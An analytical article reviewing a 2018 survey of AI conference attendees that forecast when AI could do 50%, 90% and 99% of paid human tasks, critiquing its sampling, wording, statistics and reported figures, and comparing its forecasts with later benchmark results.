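# "Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey" (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019): when AI could do 50%, 90% and 99% of paid human tasks

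## Who was surveyed in 2018, and what they were asked

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), by Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee of Auburn University, is a survey of attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. It asked when AI systems would be able to do given percentages of paid human tasks. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI would be able to do 50% of those tasks within 10 years (by 2028), 90% within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068).

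### Why another survey

By 2018, researchers had been polling one another about the future of AI for more than four decades, usually about a single distant point at which machines would match humans. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to develop a computer with adult human intelligence. Their answers were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a nonprofit that catalogues such surveys and has run several of its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the respondents as participants in a lecture series at University College London. That looks like a mistake, because Michie's 1973 article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, was based on lectures delivered there, but the respondents were people working in or close to machine intelligence.

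The next relevant surveys came much later. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project of building machines with general rather than specialised abilities. It asked about three milestones: passing the Turing test, passing a third-grade school exam and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can practise most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, using a stricter definition of HLMI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about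 Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) returned to Müller and Bostrom's definition and surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 roboticists and several hundred readers of a news website.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this left out the part of the future that mattered most for planning. An expert who dates a far-off milestone may assume ordinary progress towards it and overlook AI that speeds up AI research, a state effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or a sudden fall in the cost of computation. Changes along the way could alter everything after them, so they wanted forecasts of stages that are closer and easier to imagine. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda from the following year, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and other colleagues (2020) added that nobody had a metric for progress towards a target as ambitious as HLMI, and that forecasters had made little effort on other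 kinds of advanced AI that could transform society.

The complaint fits the headline questions of the earlier surveys better than it fits their other questions. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and Walsh had respondents sort 70 occupations by whether automation threatened them within two decades. But nobody had asked about the stages between AI being able to do a little of all paid work and nearly all of it. The argument about overlooked changes applies just as well to the 2018 survey's own questions about 99% of tasks. The survey improves on earlier ones mainly through its near-term questions, because those forecasts fall due soon enough for someone to check them.

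### Transformative AI, and a questionnaire that leaves it out

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee define transformative AI as AI that "significantly transforms society by replacing humans" in a large portion of economically useful work, which they set at 50% or more. The definition covers AGI, HLMI and superintelligence. It also covers specialised systems that together replace humans in at least half of the work, even if no general system exists. They had in mind Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", in which advanced AI arrives as a collection of such specialised systems.

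The survey therefore distinguishes two routes. The first is many narrow AI systems, each specialised for one task or class of tasks, whose abilities are counted together. The second is a broadly capable system, a single algorithm that can handle a wide variety of tasks. The higher the percentage of human tasks it can do, the closer it comes to what others call AGI.

The questionnaire did not contain the term "transformative AI" or any term for general intelligence. Respondents were asked only about AI systems able to do a percentage of human tasks at or above the level of a typical human. Five years earlier, Müller and Bostrom had coined "high-level machine intelligence" because existing terms would have tied their questionnaire to particular camps. But their definition left open what "most" professions meant, as they later conceded. A percentage avoids that particular vagueness. Leaving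 out "transformative AI" was probably wise too, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves called the term poorly defined and often ambiguous in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* at the end of 2019.

### The three conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), both large mainstream meetings, took place back to back in Stockholm from 10 to 19 July 2018. The third conference was the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI), held in Prague from 21 to 25 August. It combined the annual AGI conference, a conference on cognitive architectures inspired by biology, and a workshop on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

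The authors say they selected attendees at random and asked them to take part. Those who agreed gave an email address and received a link to the survey, then up to two reminders. The authors collected 406 addresses and received 203 responses, of which 164 were complete. For the statistical analysis, they sorted the 164 respondents into graduate students, academics, researchers, engineers, executives and founders. They excluded as non-experts seven people who fitted none of these roles and worked in fields such as human resources, sales and journalism, which left 157.

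The overall completion rate of 40.4% is correct, but the July 2019 version's rates for individual conferences do not match its own counts.

| | ICML and IJCAI | HLAI conference |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, as stated | 286 | 120 |
| Complete responses, as stated | 119 | 45 |
| Completion rate these counts give | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| Completion rate, as stated | 37.5% | 50.6% |
| Addresses the stated rate would require | 317 | 89 |

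The numbers in the last row also add up to 406, so the stated rates were probably calculated from a different split of the same addresses, and one of the two splits is wrong. The error affects which group appears more likely to respond. The stated rates are higher for people at the HLAI conference, which would match Müller and Bostrom's survey, where 65% of the AGI group replied compared with 31% overall. But the stated counts give the HLAI group a slightly lower response rate than the people in Stockholm.

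The 40.4% completion rate makes participation look higher than it was, because its base of 406 people excludes anyone who declined on the spot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not describe a list of attendees or a way of drawing names from it, so "at random" may mean little more than stopping whoever was there. Grace and colleagues instead wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, without mentioning the subject in the invitation, and 352 (21%) replied. They then compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no such comparison. Although the response rate in the Grace survey is about half the 2018 survey's completion rate, it is easier to tell whom its answers represent, because the group invited is known.

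Another difficulty is that people from the HLAI conference make up 27% of the complete responses, surely far more than the share of AI researchers who work on human-level AI. Walsh expected researchers in AGI to be "predisposed to the early arrival of HLMI". AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) explains such a lean by noting that people who think a goal is near are more likely to take it up, and that people tend to be optimistic about their own projects. It adds that these researchers may also have the most relevant expertise, so an early date from them is not simply an error to correct for. Müller and Bostrom's data show a moderate gap, with the median year for an even chance of HLMI being 2040 in their AGI group and 2050 among the most-cited AI authors. Forecasts in the 2018 survey also differed by conference, and the difference was statistically significant.

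The pooled medians therefore depend on the mix of respondents from Stockholm and Prague, and a different mix would have changed them. They are decent evidence of what people at these meetings thought in 2018, at least those willing to spend time on a questionnaire about automation. They are weaker evidence about AI researchers in general, and they tell us almost nothing about some subgroups, such as women, of whom there were only seven in the sample.

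### The questions

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee refined the main questions through interviews with machine learning experts. The form also asked for each respondent's name, employer and job title, so the answers were not anonymous to the people collecting them.

The survey included four calibration questions to test how well respondents could forecast. Each asked for the probability of an event whose outcome would be known before long, so that an analyst could later check who judged probabilities well. Some of the outcomes were still unknown in 2019, so the authors tried a simpler test. They reasoned that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future, and flagged the 41 of 157 experts who had answered 0% or 100% to any of the four questions. They called the results inconclusive.

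Eight content questions made up the core. Six dealt with "human tasks", meaning "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". A job consists of many such tasks, and in the authors' example AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. The opening question asked what percentage of human tasks AI systems could feasibly complete at present, in five years and in ten years. (This percentage is the task share.)

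Five scenarios followed, on three pages:

- narrow systems that can collectively do 50% of human tasks
- narrow systems at 90%, and a broadly capable system at 90%
- narrow systems at 99%, and a broadly capable system at 99%

The survey did not ask about a broadly capable system at 50%, because the authors could not imagine a single system that broad doing only half of the tasks. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until its probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. They could enter any number, but the authors treated anything above 5,000 years as "never". They took this threshold from Müller and Bostrom, though the menu in that survey ended at the year 5000, not 5,000 years ahead. The online form let respondents continue after entering only one number. Some left the other boxes empty, and the authors had to discard those answers.

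All respondents saw the scenarios in the same order, from 50% of tasks to 99%. Someone who has just answered "25 years" for 90% of tasks is unlikely to answer "20 years" for 99%, and may feel they should leave a gap between the two. This order keeps each person's answers consistent, but it also means that their date for 99% partly depends on their date for 90%. No second group answered in a different order, so we can't tell how large this effect is.

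The last two questions were about computing power. Respondents saw an OpenAI chart showing that the computation used to train landmark AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous six years. They gave the probability that this trend would continue for five more years, and for ten. Then they estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computation. Most survey pages had room for comments, and 54 people left 119 comments in total.

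### Two ways to ask for a date

All five scenarios use the fixed-probabilities framing, in which respondents are given a probability and estimate the time. The alternative is the fixed-years framing, in which they are given a time and estimate the probability.

Suppose a city is building a bridge. Under fixed probabilities, someone asks you how many years it will take for the chance that the bridge has opened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and you answer 2, 4 and 10. Under fixed years, they ask how likely the bridge is to open within 2, 4 and 10 years. If your beliefs are consistent, you will answer 10%, 50% and 90%, because both sets of questions cover the same three pairs of years and probabilities.

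Grace and colleagues used both fixed-probability and fixed-year framings, and found that the choice affected the answers to all their prediction questions. They knew of no clear evidence on which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only fixed probabilities for their scenarios, because three points per person are enough to fit a probability curve. Any bias from that framing therefore remains in their results.

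The survey's opening question asks what percentage of tasks AI could do by given years. The paper lists it under the heading "fixed years", so it is easy to misread as asking for a probability. A respondent who writes 60% for 2028 is giving a best guess at the share of tasks AI could do by then, not how sure they are of that guess.

### From "transformative AI" to "labor displacement"

The paper first appeared as a preprint in January 2019, and the authors revised it that July. In July 2020 the survey became part of Gruetzemacher's doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, alongside interviews, an analysis of publication data and a structured consultation of experts. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published the final article in December 2020 under a new title, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, and the article presents the work as "a survey of AI practitioners".

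The headline medians are the same in both versions, but the audience is different. "Transformative AI" is a term from AI policy circles, while the article is written for researchers on the future of work, who study how automation affects employment. The best-known result in that field is Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at risk within about two decades. Studies of this type sort occupations into those at risk and those not, so they offer little insight into a world in which machines can do nearly everything. The article concludes that the field should take such extreme scenarios more seriously, given the probabilities that people in AI assign to them.

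"Practitioners" is also a more modest word than "experts", and better suits a sample of students, engineers and company founders. "Labor displacement" is less apt. The respondents estimated when AI could feasibly do certain tasks, and the 2019 version says that the study leads to no conclusions about economic impact. Yet the article's highlights present one of these estimates as a forecast of "90% labor displacement from AI". A machine can be able to do a task for years before anyone loses work to it, and nobody at the three conferences was asked how long that would take.

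## What a share of paid human tasks measures

All the dated forecasts in the 2018 survey are about the task share, which is the percentage of human tasks that AI systems could feasibly do at or above the level of a typical human. No statistical office measures this share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave respondents a definition but no list of tasks, so two people who agreed entirely about the future of AI could still give different dates for 50%.

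### The wording

The word "unique" in "unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do" suggests that each kind of task counts once, however many people do it. On this reading, driving lorries and tuning pianos each add one task to the total, even though far more people drive lorries. "Currently paid" limits the list to work that people were paid to do in 2018. Childcare is included because nannies are paid for it, even though parents get no wage for looking after their own children. A kind of work that first appeared in 2021 is excluded.

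"Feasible" has at least two readings. It could mean that anyone can buy an AI product that does the task, or that engineers could build one from known methods if they had the money. In the abstract of their 2020 article, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write of tasks that "could be automated with existing AI", which fits the second reading better. A respondent who took the first reading would give a later date than one who took the second, even if both expected the same progress.

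The comparison with a typical human is also unclear. Most adults cannot remove an appendix or draft a merger agreement, so an AI system that did either as well as a typical member of the public would be useless. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee presumably meant a typical person among those who do the task for a living. Luke Muehlhauser had avoided the problem in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), a short study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, by comparing the machine with "the median-skilled human who is being paid to do that job". In the highlights of the 2020 article, Gruetzemacher and colleagues add to the confusion by describing AI systems that "outperform humans", which is a higher bar than the one in the questionnaire.

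### Many narrow systems or one broad one

The survey's narrow scenarios count all the tasks that AI systems can do collectively, even if one program reads X-rays and another plans delivery routes. The broad scenarios require a single system to do all the tasks counted. A single system that can do 90% of tasks would also satisfy the narrow scenario for 90%, so a consistent respondent must date the narrow scenario no later than the broad one.

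The narrow scenarios follow Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. AI systems provide services in the sense that they perform tasks. Developers can automate human tasks one after another, and since AI research also consists of tasks, AI services can increasingly help to develop further services. Together, these services could in time cover nearly every task, including ones nobody had thought of at the start. Agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals, are then one kind of product among many. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

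The survey's narrow scenarios only partly match Drexler's comprehensive AI services. AI that can do 50% of tasks is hardly comprehensive, and Drexler's services include broad as well as narrow ones. But the scenarios share his idea that AI could take over most work without any single system being able to do most of it.

The survey had no scenario for a broadly capable system at 50%, but large language models have turned out to be much like one, since people were using a single model for many different tasks long before any model could do most paid work. These models also make it hard to separate narrow systems from broad ones. If three companies build a legal assistant, a coding tool and a customer service agent on the same model, an observer could count three narrow systems or one broad one. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler thought that the services model still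 fitted reality quite well, but admitted that language models had diverged far from anything he anticipated in his 2019 report. This ambiguity doesn't affect the pooled task share, which includes the tasks either way, but it makes the survey's comparison between narrow and broad systems harder to interpret today.

### Half of what?

Suppose an economy consists of ten tasks. AI can do the five that are short and well paid, but not the five that are long and badly paid. (This example and the numerical ones below are invented for illustration and do not come from the survey.)

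| | Hours per task | Pay per hour | Total hours | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks AI can do | 40 | $40 | 200 | $8,000 |
| Five tasks AI cannot do | 160 | $20 | 800 | $16,000 |
| AI's share of the total | | | 20% | 33% |

If AI can do the short tasks but not the long ones, its share is 50% by count, 20% by hours and 33% by pay. If it could do only the long tasks, its share would still be 50% by count, but 80% by hours and 67% by pay.

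Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say whether they mean a share of the number of tasks or a share of hours or pay. The word "unique" suggests a count, but their definition of transformative AI refers to "economically useful work", which sounds more like hours or pay. The difference matters most for the 50% scenario, since 50% is also their threshold for transformative AI. In the first version of the example, AI passes the threshold by count while people still do four-fifths of the work. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was more careful in 2016. In a passage reproduced in the online reference entry *Transformative AI*, one way for AI to qualify is to be capable of the tasks that account for most full-time jobs worldwide, or for over half of total world wages.

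A count also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose a clerk has two tasks, processing invoices and settling disputes with suppliers, and AI can do only the first. The task share is 50%. If the invoice work is instead counted as four tasks (scanning, checking, coding and paying), AI can do four tasks out of five, or 80%. If the disputes are counted as four tasks and the invoices as one, the share is 20%. The clerk's work and the software are the same in each case. Measuring the share in hours or pay avoids this problem, because splitting a task does not change the time it takes. Using a published list of tasks also avoids it, but means accepting someone else's divisions. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers used this approach, tying its tasks to O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

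Fixing the list of tasks in 2018 keeps the target constant, but over 25 or 50 years the list becomes outdated. If AI could do 90% of the 2018 tasks by 2043, measured in hours, but people and machines then spent half of all working time on new kinds of tasks that AI could not do, AI's share of the work of 2043 would be 45%. A shift like this is likely, because people who lose work to machines tend to look for work that machines do badly.

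### From tasks to jobs

"Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey" gives the example of a lawyer, half of whose tasks AI might do. The lawyer would still have a job, but the firm could handle the same cases with fewer people or take on more cases. The share of tasks AI could do does not determine how many lawyers the firm needs, or even how many jobs AI could do from start to finish.

Suppose that every job consists of 20 tasks and no two jobs have a task in common. If there is a 90% chance that AI can do any given task, independently of the others, then AI can do all 20 tasks in about 12% of jobs (0.9^20). At 99%, it can do all 20 in about 82% of jobs (0.99^20). Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is probably false. The tasks that AI can't do may cluster in certain jobs, such as those that need manual skill, or nearly every job may contain one or two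 of them.

| Task share | Jobs AI can do entirely if the gaps fall in as few jobs as possible | If the gaps fall independently | If the gaps are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about one in a million | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% | 80% |

If AI could do 90% of tasks, it could therefore do anywhere from none to nine in ten jobs in full. The range is much narrower at 99%, but only because of the assumption that jobs have no tasks in common. If "unique" means that a task counts once however many jobs include it, AI could do 99% of tasks and hardly any complete jobs, because the last 1% could consist of a few things that almost everyone has to do at work, such as taking responsibility for a decision or calming an angry customer.

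The tasks that AI cannot do may also delay the ones it can. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 99% of the tasks instantly. If the remaining 1% account for one of those days, the project goes a hundred times faster. If they account for 20, it goes only five times faster. A drug trial that has to run for two years is a bottleneck of this kind.

Muehlhauser, however, points out that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on a list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. If so, the changes that matter most could come long before the date for 99%, especially if machines master AI research early. The last 1% of tasks might seriously hinder the replacement of workers without slowing the transformation of society.

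### Cost and adoption

The 2018 survey's questions specified a percentage of tasks and a level of skill but set no limit on cost, and respondents had to assume any other conditions themselves. If an AI system needs $200 of computation for a task that a person does for $20, the task counts as feasible for AI, but hardly any employer will use AI for it. Muehlhauser's version of high-level machine intelligence is more specific. The machine must match the median worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost of the human. Muehlhauser suggests changing the numbers to suit the purpose. Someone interested in the job market might ask about 70% of occupations, 12 months of training and the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as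 AI research and computer security, and ask about workers at the 90th percentile, at any cost.

Employers might not use AI systems even when they are cheap and capable. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives three reasons why some tasks could stay with humans. People may keep a task that machines do better because the machines are more valuable doing other tasks. Customers may prefer a human. And some decisions may seem to require a person's moral judgment.

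These are reasons against adoption, but two of them also make feasibility less clear. If an audience pays partly to see a human play the piano, a machine may be unable to do the pianist's task at all. The same may be true of a judge passing sentence. Such cases make little difference to a forecast for 50% of tasks, but they could change a forecast for 99% from 50 years to never.

### What the measure is good for

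The task share still has advantages over asking about "human-level AI". It comes in degrees, so forecasters can give dates for several stages. It avoids the word "intelligence", so people who disagree about whether a machine thinks can agree that it has drafted a usable contract. It also counts what a large collection of specialised programs can do, which a question about one general machine would miss. Muehlhauser favours this focus on results, arguing that what machines can do matters more than how they do it and is probably easier to predict.

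Asking about capability rather than job loss is also an advantage, as long as readers keep the two separate. AI researchers know something about what machines will be able to do, but a question about jobs would have required them to guess about wages, employment law and what customers will accept, which they have no special knowledge of. It was therefore sensible to leave out adoption, but the omission of cost is harder to defend, because the price of running a system is partly a technical matter and almost anything might count as feasible if price is ignored.

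In their 2020 research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and "unambiguously evaluable" to be valuable. They give chess as a successful example. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. The share of paid human tasks that AI could do doesn't meet this standard, because paid work has no accepted rating system like the one for chess.

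Despite the vagueness, a respondent who kept one meaning in mind throughout has given a usable order of events and usable gaps between 50%, 90% and 99%. A median across respondents is less reliable, because it may mix people who were counting tasks with people who were thinking of hours or whole jobs. Respondents' estimates of the share AI could do at present, in five years and in ten covered the entire range of possibilities. Part of that spread must reflect different views of the technology, but such wide disagreement about the present suggests that they were not all measuring the same thing.

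### From a share of work to degrees of change

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee noted in 2019 that there was no consensus on how much change should count as transformative. By the end of that year Gruetzemacher had abandoned the labour threshold. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, the first version of Gruetzemacher's paper with Whittlestone, lists the survey's definition among several others. It criticises the definition because replacing half of economically useful work is only a lower bound, and because it is unclear how the definition treats new kinds of work.

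They proposed classifying AI by how far it changes society. Their core requirement is that the change be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity meets this test because hospitals and trade depend on it so heavily that removing it would probably kill a great many people. Changes also differ in how general, fundamental and extreme they are. Transformative AI would resemble a single general purpose technology such as electricity, while radically transformative AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They give comprehensive AI services and a broadly capable system as examples of radically transformative AI, so the two routes that the survey kept separate lead to the same level.

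The final version, published in *Futures* in 2022, has three levels instead of two, adding one for change confined to a single important area of life. Nuclear weapons are the historical example. They took over hardly any paid tasks but permanently changed warfare and relations between great powers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI surveillance might similarly cause an irreversible change in how far authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, which the share of paid tasks AI can do would barely reflect.

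The new scheme covers more of what people fear and hope for from AI, but it is much harder to use for forecasting. Because the levels refer to effects on society, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that one can only hypothesise about which AI systems belong to which level. A survey can ask when AI will be able to do half of all paid tasks, and someone can roughly check the answer ten years later, but it may take decades to find out whether a change in society is irreversible.

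## What the respondents forecast, and what has happened since

The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do half of all human tasks by 2023, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by about 2047. The table gives the medians that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report for all five scenarios, with calendar years counted from summer 2018.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
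|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | 5 years (2023) | 10 years (2028) | 28.5 years (2047) |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 10 years (2028) | 25 years (2043) | 50 years (2068) |
| 90% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 15 years (2033) | 32.5 years (2051) | 60 years (2078) |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | 25 years (2043) | 50 years (2068) | 99 years (2117) |
| 99% of tasks, one broadly capable system | 30 years (2048) | 50 years (2068) | 100 years (2118) |

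The median forecast gave narrow systems an even chance of being able to do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Requiring a single system to do all of those tasks added seven and a half years to the 90% forecast and nothing to the 99% forecast. Respondents may have thought that once AI could do nearly everything, one system could do it all. Or they may have expected a difference, but enough of them rounded to 50 years that the medians came out the same.

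### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent's three answers are three points on a curve showing how likely the milestone is to have arrived by a given year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a full curve to each person's points, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine a gamma curve. Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and let t₁₀, t₅₀ and t₉₀ be the years that someone entered for 10%, 50% and 90%. The usual least-squares method picks the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

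(F(t₁₀) − 0.1)² + (F(t₅₀) − 0.5)² + (F(t₉₀) − 0.9)²

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes near the three answers without hitting all of them. The authors then took the median of the respondents' probabilities at each point in time as the aggregate forecast. AI Impacts also fits gamma curves in its surveys but takes the mean curve.

| Scenario | Median answer for 50% | Aggregate forecast for 50% | Mean answer for 50% |
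|---|---|---|---|
| 50% narrow | 10 years | 11.6 years | 22.0 years |
| 90% narrow | 25 years | 24.8 years | 65.2 years |
| 90% broad | 32.5 years | 33.2 years | 60.6 years |
| 99% narrow | 50 years | 50.4 years | 78.1 years |
| 99% broad | 50 years | 56.5 years | 106.2 years |

The first two columns of figures are close, but this is not independent confirmation, because the median curve reaches 50% at the median of everyone's fitted 50% dates. Fitting the curves smooths out the round numbers and puts about six years between the two 99% scenarios, where the raw medians show no gap.

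The authors also put 95% confidence intervals around the curves by redrawing their sample 10,000 times. These intervals show how much the result depends on which attendees answered, but not whether the attendees were right.

The means are misleading because a few enormous answers dominate them. The authors accepted any answer up to 5,000 years, so in a group of 150 people a single answer of 4,000 years adds about 27 years to the mean and barely changes the median. The means are also inconsistent with each other. For a 90% chance, the mean is 184 years for narrow systems that can do 90% of tasks but 175 years for narrow systems that can do 99%, even though any system that can do 99% of tasks can also do 90% of them. This is probably because more people gave answers over the limit in the 99% scenarios, and the authors removed those answers.

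### The respondents who said "never"

Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer that counted as "never". All 15 gave such an answer for both 99% scenarios. Eight did so for a broadly capable system at 90% of tasks, six for narrow systems at 90% and five for narrow systems at 50%. In the comments, some confirmed that they meant the scenario would never happen or was impossible. Others may have meant only that it might never happen, which is all that an answer of 100 years for a 10% chance and 10,000 years for a 90% chance implies.

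The authors could not use these answers in their calculations, so they discarded them separately for each scenario. Discarding the latest answers makes a median earlier. If all the other responses were usable, the median for a 99% scenario is the 75th earliest of 149 answers without the 15 discarded ones. Counting those 15 as the latest answers moves it to between the 82nd and 83rd of 164. The median for half of all tasks moves much less, from the 80th answer to the same point, because only five answers were discarded.

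Converting those ranks into years would require the individual answers. The shift could be zero if many people wrote "50", or a decade or more if the next common answer was much later. Either way, the early bias is larger in the dates for 99% of tasks than in those for 50%, and "an even chance by 2068" leaves out the nearly one in ten respondents who doubted that it would ever happen.

### Fifteen years or twenty-five?

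The two published versions of the survey give different dates for a 10% chance of AI automating 99% of human tasks. In the abstract of the 2020 journal article, the median forecast is 15 years, or 2033 (and 10 years for 90% of tasks). In the 2019 version, it is 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broadly capable one, both in the 2040s.

The simplest explanation is that someone may have copied the right numbers from the 2019 table but given them the wrong label. In that table, 10 and 15 years are the medians for 90% of tasks, with narrow systems and with one broad system respectively. A new analysis of the data could also have changed the result, although the medians for a 50% chance are identical in both versions. The 2019 figures are safer to quote because they fit the aggregate curves, which reach 10% after 22 and 28 years, and leave a believable gap between 90% and 99% of tasks. The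 10-year figure for 90% of tasks is the same in both versions, so this doubt doesn't apply to it.

### What the conference explains

To find out who gave earlier dates, the authors ran a regression, which estimates how much answers differ between groups when other known characteristics are held equal. The characteristics were occupation, region of residence, conference and gender. For each scenario, they modelled the logarithm of the years to a 50% chance and, as a measure of uncertainty, the logarithm of the gap between the 10% and 90% answers.

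Because of the logarithms, the coefficients can be converted into percentage differences. For a broadly capable system that could do 99% of paid human tasks, the coefficient for the HLAI conference in Prague is −0.774. Assuming natural logarithms, e^−0.774 is about 0.46, so people at that conference forecast about 54% fewer years than otherwise similar people in Stockholm. A forecast of 60 years in Stockholm would correspond to roughly 28 in Prague.

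| Scenario | Fewer years to a 50% chance at HLAI | p-value | Smaller 10%–90% gap at HLAI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% narrow | 31% | 0.061 | 41% | 0.043 |
| 90% narrow | 49% | 0.002 | 57% | 0.001 |
| 90% broad | 50% | below 0.001 | 51% | 0.004 |
| 99% narrow | 46% | 0.002 | 46% | 0.019 |
| 99% broad | 54% | below 0.001 | 53% | 0.005 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups really held the same views. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and the difference in dates for 50% of tasks does not meet that threshold. The 2019 abstract calls the effect significant for all forecasts, which is true only under a looser threshold. The 2020 abstract is worded more carefully and reports that the groups had similar forecasts for the current decade but differed on the more extreme scenarios. According to its highlights, the median HLAI attendee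 gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of tasks in 15 years, by 2033, which is ten years earlier than the pooled median.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that HLAI attendees were less uncertain. The attendees' forecasts did span fewer years, but mostly because their dates were earlier. Someone who answers 10, 20 and 40 years has a gap of 30 years between the first and last answers, while someone who answers 20, 40 and 80 has a gap of 60, but both are equally uncertain in proportion to their dates. In the 99% scenarios, the gap shrinks by almost exactly the same percentage as the date, so there is little sign that attendees were more confident.

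The other characteristics explain hardly anything. Without the conference, the regression has 90 coefficients, and four have p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. Even with the conference included, the models account for only about 6% to 16% of the variation in answers. Two people with the same kind of job, from the same region and at the same conference, could disagree by decades.

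The inconclusive "naïve calibration" test added little. The respondents it flagged gave wider ranges for 99% of tasks but no clearly different dates.

### A task share that reaches half too early

In answer to the survey's opening question, the median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of human tasks in 2018, and expected 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% at the start of 2026 and about 54% in December 2026. But when asked directly about 50% of tasks, the median respondent gave an even chance by 2028, and the aggregate curve reaches even odds in about 2030.

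Someone whose best guess for 2028 is 60% should think it more likely than not that AI will have passed 50% by then. The two medians therefore seem inconsistent, but individual respondents may not have been, since different people can be in the middle for different questions. The wording may have contributed, because the scenarios required work at or above the level of a typical human, and respondents may have had a lower standard in mind for the opening question. People may also become more cautious when they have to state a probability. The mismatch is two to four years, which is small compared with the disagreement among respondents.

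Their guesses about the share ranged from almost none to almost all, and the authors saw little value in them as quantitative forecasts. They paid more attention to how the answers were distributed. Most answers for 2018 and 2023 were low, with a tail of high ones. For 2028, most were high, with a tail of low ones, which at least suggests that a majority expected large changes within ten years.

### Tests of paid work

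Nobody has measured the task share in 2023 or since. The closest thing to a regularly updated measure is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which graders compare a model's work with a human professional's. SiliconANGLE (2026) says it covers economically valuable tasks across 44 fields. GPT-4o, released in 2024, won or tied in 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 launch aims to silence concerns it is falling behind Google* (2025). GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in April 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 80.3% for a rival model, Claude Opus 4.7.

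The 84.9% score is the share of comparisons the model won or tied, which differs from the share of tasks it can do. A model could score 85% by winning or tying 85% of the time on every task, in which case it can arguably do all of them, or by always winning on 85% of the tasks and always losing on the rest, in which case it can do only 85%. GDPval also tests only work that a language model can deliver as a file, so it leaves out plumbing, the hands-on part of nursing and all other physical work. OpenAI has acknowledged that future tests should cover more industries and more interactive work.

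GDPval is stricter than the survey in one respect, because it compares AI with experts rather than typical humans. Even so, the forecast of 40% for 2023 looks too high. GPT-4o, a leading general model released a year after that date, matched experts in about one comparison in seven, on desk work that suits language models. Including specialised systems would raise the share somewhat, and comparing AI with typical humans would raise it more, but probably not to 40% of *all* paid tasks.

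The forecast for 2028 has held up better. As a rough calculation, if we treat 84.9% as a share of tasks and assume that AI can do only the kind of work that GDPval covers, that work would have to make up about 59% of all human tasks for AI to be able to do half of them. Whether it does depends on how one counts tasks, which the survey left open. Whether the forecast comes true by 2028 will probably depend less on progress in desk work, where AI is already close, than on how much physical and face-to-face work is included in the total.

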